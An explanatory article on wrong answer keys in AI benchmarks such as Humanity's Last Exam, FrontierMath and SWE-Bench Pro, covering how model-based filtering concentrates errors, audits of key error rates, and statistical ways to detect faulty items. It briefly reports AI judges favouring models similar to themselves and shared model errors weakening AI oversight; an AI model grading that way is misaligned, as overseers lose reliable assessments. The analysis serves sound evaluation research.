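Before people reviewed a question, the submission system tested it on the leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. GPT-4o compared their answers with the contributor's key. An exact-answer question could go on to human review only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go on if at most one model got it right. The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

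Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions from 0 to 5, mainly for difficulty, originality and precise wording. Each question received one to three reviews, and the organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes. They asked reviewers to check that the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question", but excused those who lacked the background or time to do so. A reviewer who doubted the answer could choose "unsure". In the next round, the organisers and their best reviewers picked the final questions from those that scored well.

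A contributor with a wrong key was in a very different position from a GPQA writer with one, because the models' disagreement got the question past the filter and a five-minute review was unlikely to stop it. The question could then win a prize. This could happen even to a careful, honest contributor, since someone who believes a wrong answer will naturally be pleased when six AI models fail to give it.

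### Why the filter concentrates errors

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of the keys, or 5%, are wrong. The models solve 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys, so the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. If the models never match the 50 wrong keys, all 50 of those questions pass. The filtered set then has 240 questions, and 50 of them, about 21%, have wrong keys.

In general, if e is the key error rate among the submissions and a is the share of sound questions that the models solve, the error rate after filtering is

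e′ = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

With 5% wrong at the start, the result depends heavily on how good the models are.

| Sound questions the models solve | Wrong keys in the filtered set |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

Using a stronger model to filter out questions therefore makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of wrong answers in the key. Benchmark authors have to filter against better models each year to keep their tests difficult, so that share will grow unless their contributors become more accurate at the same rate.

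The formula assumes that a model never makes the same mistake as the author. If the models match the wrong key on a share m of the wrongly keyed questions, the filter removes those too, and e(1 − m) replaces the standalone e in both places. With m at 20%, the filter removes ten of the 50 wrongly keyed questions, leaving 40 among the 230 remaining questions, or 17%.

The 80% in this example is close to HLE's rate, where about 81% of attempts failed the filter. At that rate, wrong keys in only 3% of submissions would be enough to produce 18% in the filtered set. Phan and colleagues later found that experts disagreed with the key on 18% of HLE's biology, chemistry and health questions. The comparison is rough. Contributors could alter a question and try again, so an attempt isn't always a new question, and reviewers cut the 13,000 questions that passed to 2,500 public ones plus a private set.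 Some contributors must also have noticed their own mistakes when they looked at the models' answers. Still, contributors need not have been unusually careless to produce HLE's error rate.

GPQA has a mild version of the same filter, because it was designed to contain questions that non-specialists would miss. Non-specialists scored only 34%, so the filter removed few sound questions. Unlike HLE, GPQA also required specialists to agree with the key, which tended to remove unsound ones.

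### FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians built FrontierMath, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post, puts their pay at roughly $300 to $1,000.

FrontierMath answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions. A model submits a short Python program that produces its answer, and a script checks the result. Lucky guesses are almost impossible, so when several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the discrepancy is usually worth investigating. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected the wording of one of the few public problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had been giving 281,718,171,540, which was the right answer to the problem as printed, while the key contained the answer to the problem its author had meant to write.

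The same update repaired two problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. One had a faulty grader, and fixing it gave GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 a point each for answers that were already correct. The other had an error in its problem statement. Epoch AI corrected the statement and reran the stronger models, and only two solved the problem.

Few outsiders could look for such faults. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can see all the solutions except those to a set of 50, and that Epoch AI needs written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians didn't know about this arrangement when they contributed. Secrecy makes it harder for other developers to train on the answers, but it also prevented the kind of outside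 check that FutureHouse carried out on HLE, whose questions are public.

Early human reviews of FrontierMath found mistakes in about one problem in 20, according to Digital Applied. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives an estimated error rate of 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the wording and faults in the key or the checking script. It also reports that by October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

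### The disputed rate in Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers were already auditing easier benchmarks. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues reviewed questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU and released the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions had errors, including wrong keys, unclear questions and questions with several correct options. In virology the figure was 57%. MMLU's makers had collected most of its questions from existing exams and study materials and had not filtered them against strong models.

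FutureHouse audited text-only chemistry and biology questions in HLE and found that published research contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers. Phan and colleagues then ran their own check on a biology, chemistry and health subset and reported about 18%.

Most of the gap comes from how each side counted dissent. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers per question and let the question's author reply to objections. If one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's, their own rate rises to 25%, which accounts for seven of the 11 points. The remaining four points only slightly exceed FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two sets of questions weren't the same.

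Phan and colleagues give good reasons for hearing from a question's author. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence that the others didn't, such as a decades-old paper, and it confirmed the key. Some questions draw on the author's own experiments, which a literature search may not find. Others ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and a reviewer who treats such a question as open-ended will reject a reasonable key.

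But an author's reply can also keep a bad key in the benchmark. The author knows the topic well, has thought about the objection for longer than the reviewer, and wants to keep the question. The organisers are not neutral either, because they want to keep their benchmark. The 18% probably underestimates the share of disputable keys, and the 29% probably overestimates the share of wrong ones.

Phan and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They had experts check 300 questions before release and used the findings to remove or revise others with similar faults, such as open-ended wording or answers that depended on rounding. The 15.4% comes from a fresh sample of 300, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 11% to 20%. They defend the rate as normal for difficult material, comparing it to doctors' frequent disagreement about complex health questions.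 That much disagreement may be normal for the subject matter, but their paper also describes each answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

After release, the organisers offered rewards for reported errors, hired students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a model could answer just by searching the web. They also announced HLE-Rolling, an edition they would keep updating.

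### HLE-Verified

In February 2026 Zhai and colleagues published a much larger revision covering all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each problem, answer and rationale, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. The project's own experts then reviewed each item and accepted 668 (27%) unchanged.

Two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs to the items that looked fixable, and the project's experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items (46%). The other 689 (28%) remained uncertain.

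Many of the 1,143 revisions to HLE corrected only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it could check the results. Among the items that failed the initial check in engineering, the humanities and the miscellaneous category, reviewers marked roughly 67% to 77% of the problem statements as uncertain and very few as definitely wrong. These results therefore don't show that 73% of HLE's keys are faulty.

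The score changes give a better estimate of how many faults affected scoring. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and reported separate scores for the items whose problem or answer had changed.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
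| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If a model's score on the unchanged items stays the same, its overall gain is its gain on the changed items multiplied by their share of the test. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed items, so the changed items must be about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The team therefore changed the problem statement or answer of about a quarter of HLE's text-only items. Some changes were to notation, but the large gains suggest that many affected the right answer.

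The most common defect in faulty answers, by far, was that they were incorrect. This made up 97% of answer defects in biology and medicine and about 70% in chemistry, the lowest share the text reports for any subject. One computer science item concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the larger model accepts a draft when the two models are identical. The algorithm accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two models' probabilities, up to a maximum of 1, so identical models give a rate of exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when they run the same model in two ways.

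That author knew about hardware, and a colleague who builds such systems might have agreed with the key. But Zhai and colleagues decided that the question was about the algorithm. Repairing a key often requires judging what the author meant, even in a technical subject.

Another reason for caution about the corrected scores is that the revisers saw AI models' answers while deciding on the new keys. Zhai and colleagues treated these answers as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, but any tendency to trust the models would push the keys towards their answers and raise every score. The team also works at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, one of the models in the table. Qwen gained 8.2 points, but four of the other six models gained more, so the figures show no sign of favouritism. The order of the models didn't change either, although DeepSeek moved much closer to the models above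 it.

Errors in HLE had also made models look more overconfident than they were. A model that is 95% sure of a correct answer looks badly calibrated if the key is wrong. Phan and colleagues originally reported calibration errors above 70 for every model they tested, so the models' stated confidence was far from their accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the items that Zhai and colleagues changed.

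### From 7% to 42% in FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI analyzed how many FrontierMath problems were within reach of the models of that time. The analysis covered the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the levels below Tier 4. The best single run solved 29% of them, and more than a hundred runs of different models together solved 165, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that even endless repeated runs would not raise this above 70%. Allowing a cautious 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models.

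To test whether more attempts would reveal more solvable problems, Epoch AI picked ten that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. It solved none of them. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the problems were beyond the model, which was reasonable if the answer keys were right. But if a key was wrong, a model that answered correctly would also be marked wrong every time.

When the AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems in May 2026, Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were correct. Version 2 came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's change log lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Together these are 147 of the original 350, or 42%, six times the early estimate.

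Errors were about as common in the hardest problems (38% in Tier 4) as in the others (43% in Tiers 1 to 3). But Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 Tier 4 problems, compared with five of the 300 easier ones. An error in a research-level problem may be harder to fix without turning it into a different problem.

As of the October analysis, models had never solved 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and 43% of the problems in those tiers turned out to have errors. The two groups can't be identical, because a model may still get an ambiguous problem right if it reads the wording as the author did. But they probably overlap a good deal, so the errors probably explain much of what looked like a limit on the models' ability.

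The effect of the corrections can't be measured from published scores, because the scores available for the two versions are from different systems. Tech Jack Solutions reported the 48% score for Google's AI co-mathematician in May 2026, a month before the new version.

| Version | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-5 | 29% | – |
| Original | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
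| Original | Google's AI co-mathematician | – | 48% |
| Corrected | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |

The models improved greatly over this period, so the rise can't all be due to the corrections. Epoch AI's June newsletter reported that scores were higher "across the board" on the new version and that the rankings were similar. If 42% of the original problems had an error that kept a correct solver from getting credit, nobody could have scored above 58% by solving them properly, so Claude Fable 5 could not have scored 87% that way.

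High scores on the corrected version also limit how many errors can be left in it. A model that reaches the key's 12-digit number by its own reasoning has confirmed the key, unless it made the author's mistake or had seen the solution. Claude Fable 5 matches the key on 87% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so at most about 13% of those keys are likely to be wrong. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Every Tier 4 key now matches at least one model's answer. A match is weaker evidence if Epoch AI changed the key because an AI model objected to it, since a later model may make the same mistake. It is also weaker when an OpenAI model solves a problem whose solution OpenAI holds.

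### When the key is a set of hidden tests

Coding benchmarks rarely have a list of answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model receives a software project and a description of a change, and writes the code for it. Hidden tests determine whether the code passes, so they serve as the answer key. The tasks come from the history of real projects, where programmers had written each task's tests to check one particular change.

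OpenAI had been using an older benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that models had increasingly seen the benchmark's contents in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

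An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Under this process, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds:

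- Overly strict tests reject working code because it differs from the original in some detail that the description never mentions.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably guess.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete code passes.
- Misleading descriptions point towards behaviour that the tests reject.

Low-coverage tests are the only one of these faults that lets wrong solutions pass. The engineers found them in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%, a larger difference than for any other fault. Auditors who start from failed attempts can easily miss this fault because the wrong solutions passed. They can miss an error in an answer key for the same reason when a model makes the same mistake as the key's author.

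The engineers looked only at tasks the filter had flagged, so their figure leaves out any broken task the filter missed. It may also be inflated, because people who know that every task they review is suspect are more likely to find something wrong. Mixing in unflagged tasks would have tested for both problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited the entire set, gives a lower figure of 15% to 24%. The auditor counted a task as unsolvable if its description was ambiguous or its tests were too narrow, for example if they required a class to have the exact name the original programmer had chosen. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's makers and got no reply.

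Leading models went from passing 23.3% of the tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Some of those passes will be incomplete code that the tests were too weak to catch. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement correctly or remembered the original code from its training.

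### What each audit counted

The audits differ in what they examined and in what they treated as a fault, so the percentages can't rank the benchmarks by quality.

| Audit | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Wrong key, unclear question, or no single correct option | 6.5% |
| FutureHouse on HLE chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues on HLE biology, chemistry and health | Experts still disagree with the key after the author replies | 18% |
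| Phan and colleagues on all public HLE questions | The same | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues on HLE | Experts could not accept the item unchanged | 73% |
| Epoch AI on FrontierMath | An error that led Epoch AI to correct or remove the problem | 42% |
| OpenAI on SWE-Bench Pro | The description or tests can fail good code or pass bad code | 27–34% |

For example, an HLE question with the right answer but a badly argued rationale would count against the benchmark only in Zhai and colleagues' 73% figure. FutureHouse might judge a key based on an unpublished experiment to be wrong, while Phan and colleagues might judge it to be right.

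None of these percentages is a clean estimate of e, the share of items whose key is wrong, because all of them include some items whose main fault is ambiguity or real disagreement. For HLE, the two most useful figures are the 15.4% from Phan and colleagues, who let question authors defend their keys, and the 26% implied by Zhai and colleagues' scores, which excludes faults in the rationale. The 26% could still be too low because it counts all 689 uncertain items as faultless.

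## Can AI models find the errors in the keys that grade them?

When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key's, the key may be wrong. Models that know the subject will reach the same right answer, whereas mistakes can scatter across the other options. But models, like experts on a panel, can also make the same mistake, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often that happens.

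### Twelve models against the MMLU key

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key, on 69 questions. Yue and Vance resolved 63 of these disputes and found that the key was wrong in all 63. The expert review behind MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of those keys, and the other 29 errors were newly found.

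One question is how importing an entertainment system from China affects US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer is that both fall. All twelve models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so a $1,000 import adds $1,000 to consumption and subtracts $1,000 from net exports.

The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given. Replacing each key with the models' answer would have introduced two new wrong keys.

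Requiring unanimity also missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them (40%). One dissenting model prevents unanimity, even on a simple error like one that *Are We Done with MMLU?* describes, where the source's answer is B but MMLU lists C.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of the total. If the experts checked the same questions and the 63 wrong keys the models caught are 40% of all wrong keys, there are about 158 (2.9% of the questions), of which only 114 are known. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is obvious to experts is likely to be obvious to models too.

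Image recognition allows a fuller test, because people have relabelled all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard test set. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong according to the original labels. Where the relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. But the 1,892 images included only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. Just 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image the maker of a hard test wants.

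Three rates determine how many unanimous objections to a key turn out to be justified:

share of objections that are justified = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·s)

Here e is the key error rate, w is the chance that the models all agree on some other answer when the key is wrong, and s is the chance that they do when the key is right. For MMLU, w is about 40%, and s is only about 0.1% even if the key is right on all six unresolved questions. If e is 3%, more than 90% of the objections are justified. If s were also 3%, only 29% would be.

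On harder tests, s can be far higher. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines cases in which eight AI-generated answers to a medical question all agree. On MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the eight answers agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers differed from the key, which amounts to 23% of the whole benchmark. If one key in ten is wrong, wrong keys can explain at most 10 of those 23 percentage points, so at least 13 must come from shared mistakes.

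### Statistics with models as the test-takers

A unanimity test ignores split votes, but a key is also suspect if the ten best models reject it and forty weaker ones accept it. The discrimination statistics that exam boards calculate from candidates' answers can detect this pattern in AI models' answers.

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the test reveals about a model's ability, the results must follow the Rasch model, a formula from exam statistics:

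P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. On every question, the chance of a correct answer rises with ability, so models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. A question that doesn't fit this pattern may be faulty.

Truong and colleagues look for such questions with three statistics. The item-total correlation is the point-biserial correlation that exam boards use, calculated from models' results. The tetrachoric correlation compares two questions, assuming that a model gets each one right or wrong depending on whether its underlying skill is above or below a threshold. The scalability coefficient measures whether a question is related to all the others more strongly than chance would produce.

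Suppose 100 models answer two true-or-false questions. Fifty get both right, 30 get both wrong, 10 get only the first right and 10 get only the second right. The tetrachoric correlation between the questions has the same sign as 50 × 30 − 10 × 10, so it is positive. If the second question has the wrong key, all its marks flip. Now 10 models are marked right on both, 10 are marked wrong on both, 50 are marked right on only the first and 30 on only the second. The calculation becomes 10 × 10 − 50 × 30, so the correlation is negative.

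People had already identified 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and none of the three statistics flagged all of them. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions the method flagged. A sound question can also have negative correlations if it tests a skill that otherwise strong models lack. For instance, Land found that reward models, which developers train to rate other models' answers, do relatively well at judging which answer people prefer and relatively badly on factual questions.

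Land's audit, published in May 2026, used 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. It fits this curve to each question:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(match) is the chance that a model of ability θ gives the keyed answer, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets the curve's steepness. The floor, c, is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. On a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land therefore fits each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, which lets the second curve fall towards zero as ability rises. The better the second curve fits compared with the first, the more reason there is to suspect the key.

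Of the 200 questions ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. A much simpler method, which ranks questions by how many of the ten best models answer differently from the key, reached 91.5%. Most of the signal therefore comes from those differences.

Land's 95% relies on GPT-5.4, not human experts, to decide which labels were wrong. GPT-5.4 weighed several strong models' judgments, so a mistake shared by those models could count as a successful detection. The audit also assumed every GPQA key was correct, because checking them requires specialists. The 84% from Truong and colleagues is better evidence because experts confirmed the flaws, but it is their best result, not an average.

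Land's method also misses many faults. Of the 874 questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer. The same was true of 3% of the roughly 18,000 others it scored, so the method found about 700 faulty questions and missed about 550. Land's curves and the correlations both rely on differences between models, so they reveal little about a question that every model answers the same way. Land set aside 1,685 such questions and separately examined the ones where every model disagreed with the key.

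Other audits change the questions. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replaced the wrong options with city names and flagged the questions that models still missed. This can reveal a garbled question or a meaningless key, but it is less suited to catching a plausible wrong key, which would still look like the best choice next to three cities.

### An AI audit of medical keys

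*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared twelve models on 3,076 medical questions from four benchmarks. All twelve disagreed with the key on 107 questions, and at least eight gave the same answer on 94 of those. For example, one question asks whether the Barthel index, a score of everyday abilities, alone adequately measures how stroke patients fare. The key's answer is yes, and every model answered no.

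Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 of the keys. They gave it each question with its options and key, but not the other models' answers. It chose its own answer before rating the key, and flagged 136 questions. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the flags.

| Questions | Audited | Flags upheld | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
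|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models miss | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models solve (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 upheld flags were for wrong or outdated keys, and most of the others were for ambiguous questions. Majority agreement was also a weaker signal here than unanimity was on MMLU. Of the 94 questions on which at least eight models agreed against the key, the flag was upheld for 59, and the reviewer gave the same answer as the models on only 45. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flags for clinicians to review, but clinicians have not yet ruled on them.

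Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The only change in the ranking was that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, after the two had been tied. Neither result shows that the flags were right, because every model had missed 65 of the removed questions. Dropping those had to raise every score and could not change the order. For a model that scores 88%, those 65 questions alone account for a gain of about 1.9 points.

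### Shared mistakes

Models can share a mistake because they learned from the same faulty text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions whose answers differ between the first published version of an official text and its corrected version. On three questions, all five gave the uncorrected answer. One of the three was about a test for plastics that touch food. The original EU regulation made the test optional, and the correction made it mandatory. If a benchmark included that question with the correct answer, all five models would disagree with the key.

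Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Their measure compares two models' agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.800 − 0.653)/0.347, or about 0.42. A κ of zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

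Goel and colleagues calculated κ for 130 models and found that it rises with capability, even between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a later study of AI judges, found that more accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models both answered a question wrong on MMStar, a set of questions about images, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected by chance.

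Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. The formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent votes would have made them right 99.99% of the time.

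These measurements count errors against a key, so when the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. Better models reach the right answer more often, so wrong keys could explain part of the rise that Goel and colleagues found. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this effect in questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect keys changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so most of the shared error in that test was real.

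An AI adjudicator may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it reviews. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without a key, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), three AI judges reviewed questions about images without seeing the key's answer or the tested model's. The researchers had checked 100 of the tested model's apparent failures by hand. Among these, the judges rejected the key's answer in 35 of the 37 cases where it was wrong, but also in 12 of the 45 cases where the model had really made a mistake.

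Flags can be even less reliable in research-level subjects. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that a computational astrophysicist looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew and quickly saw that some of the supposed errors were the AI's mistakes. One flagged statement, that a paper's simulations matched observations, was perhaps generous, but there was evidence for it. These few cases don't give an error rate for the whole list.

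### The bias from reviewing only conflicts

Auditors save time by reviewing only the items where the models' answers differ from the key, but this makes the corrected scores too high.

| | Model matches key | Model differs from key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key is right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Key is wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model scores 83.0% on a 1,000-item benchmark with 100 wrong keys. It matches the wrong key on 20 of those items and answers 70 of the other 80 correctly, so its true score is 88.0%. If reviewers check all 170 items where the model and the key disagree, and make no mistakes, they will correct 80 keys and raise the model's score to 90.0%. That is two points too high, because the model still gets credit for the 20 items where it made the same mistake as the key.

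The excess is the key error rate multiplied by the match rate, which is the share of wrongly keyed items on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Here it is 10% × 20%, or 2%. Reviewers' mistakes can add to it. If they wrongly side with the model on nine of its 90 genuine errors, the model's score rises to 90.9%. A review limited to conflicts cannot lower a model's score, because the model already scored zero on those items.

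Medical researchers had the same problem when they compared new DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia with cell culture, which misses some cases. When the two tests disagreed, they often used a third test to settle the result, but when the two agreed, they assumed the result was right. This practice, called discrepant analysis, makes the new test look better than it is. The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised it in *The Lancet* in 1996.

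A similar bias may have affected a large physics audit. Sous (2026) reports in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that experts blamed faulty keys, graders or questions for most of the audited answers first marked wrong. After corrections and exclusions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of HLE rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the answers first marked right did not get the same scrutiny, 78.7% is somewhat too high. But the bias is unlikely to explain most of the 31-point rise, because two solvers who get an open-ended physics problem wrong seldom give the same wrong answer.

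The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreed items as well. In the example, 20 of the 830 agreed items have wrong keys, so a sample of 200 should turn up about five. Applying that rate to all 830 lowers the inflated 900 by about 21 and brings the score back to about 88%, with a 95% range of roughly 85% to 89%. The sample raises the number of items to review from 170 to 370, still far fewer than 1,000.

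Nananukul and Kejriwal did a small version of this check on 60 random questions and found no bad keys, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, as many as 70 bad keys could remain among the 1,448 questions that all twelve models solved, more than the 65 flags upheld among the questions that every model missed. Their audit did not sample another 1,076 questions, on which the four leading models agreed but at least one weaker model failed.

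Reviewers should not know which answer is the key, or they may defer to it or look for faults in it. On a disputed item, the organiser can show both answers in random order without saying where they came from. An agreed item has only one answer, so reviewers would know it was the key. To prevent this, the organiser can add a plausible wrong answer and mix these items with the disputed ones. Having reviewers solve each question before they see any proposed answer, as GPQA's specialists did, is even safer but slower.

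## How does a faulty key distort a score?

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the keys to 100 of them are wrong. A model correctly answers 95% of the 900 items with correct keys, which earns it 855 points. On the other 100 items, it gets a point only when its answer matches the key's wrong answer, which happens five times. Its score is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%.

Write S for the observed score, e for the key error rate, a for the model's accuracy on soundly keyed items, and m for its match rate on the wrongly keyed ones. Then

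S = a(1 − e) + me

How often a model matches a wrong key depends partly on the format. A model that guesses among four options will match a wrong key a quarter of the time, but it will almost never match a wrong 12-digit number by chance. Models tend to match the key more often on ambiguous items than on plain keying errors, because a model may read the question as its author did.

### Scores above the ceiling

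A model that never reproduces a wrong key has an m of zero, so it can't score above 1 − e, which is 90% in the example. To score higher, it must match at least this share of the wrong keys:

m ≥ (S − (1 − e)) / e

If 10% of a key's answers are wrong, a model has to match at least half of those wrong answers to score 95%. The leading models' 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro is also higher than a model could score without passing any broken tasks, if OpenAI's engineers were right about how many tasks are broken.

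The model may have memorised the answers, or it may make the same mistakes as the key's authors. The auditors may also have overestimated e.

Memorisation is easiest to recognise when nobody could work out the keyed answer from the question. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found such a case in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the problem statements from a 2023 contest, and GPT-5 gave the right number without seeing the contest papers. When a question can be solved from its text, testers can change a detail and see whether the model still gives the old answer. In the carnival problem from GSM8K, a model that still answers $2,280 after Sarah's $300 is changed to $500 is probably reciting the key.

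Testers can also compare a model's scores on published items with its scores on matched items that it can't have seen. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that benchmark authors set aside a random share of their items for this purpose before release, because writing a matching set afterwards is expensive. Looking for traces of memorised items inside the model works less well. The paper cites a method that did barely better than chance on items that appeared only once or twice in training.

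A private test set also gives limited protection. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five ways answers can leak and finds that a private set addresses only one.

If the model shares the authors' mistakes, other models should make them too, including models whose training ended before the benchmark came out. For example, a slide is suspected of having misled the person who wrote HLE's question about ampules. A model that had read that slide might answer "one hour" without ever having seen HLE, and it should also get new questions about ampules wrong in the same way.

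To find out whether e is too high, specialists can re-solve a random sample of the items whose keyed answers the auditors called wrong, without knowing which answer is the key. If the specialists often arrive at the keyed answer, the auditors were too quick to reject it.

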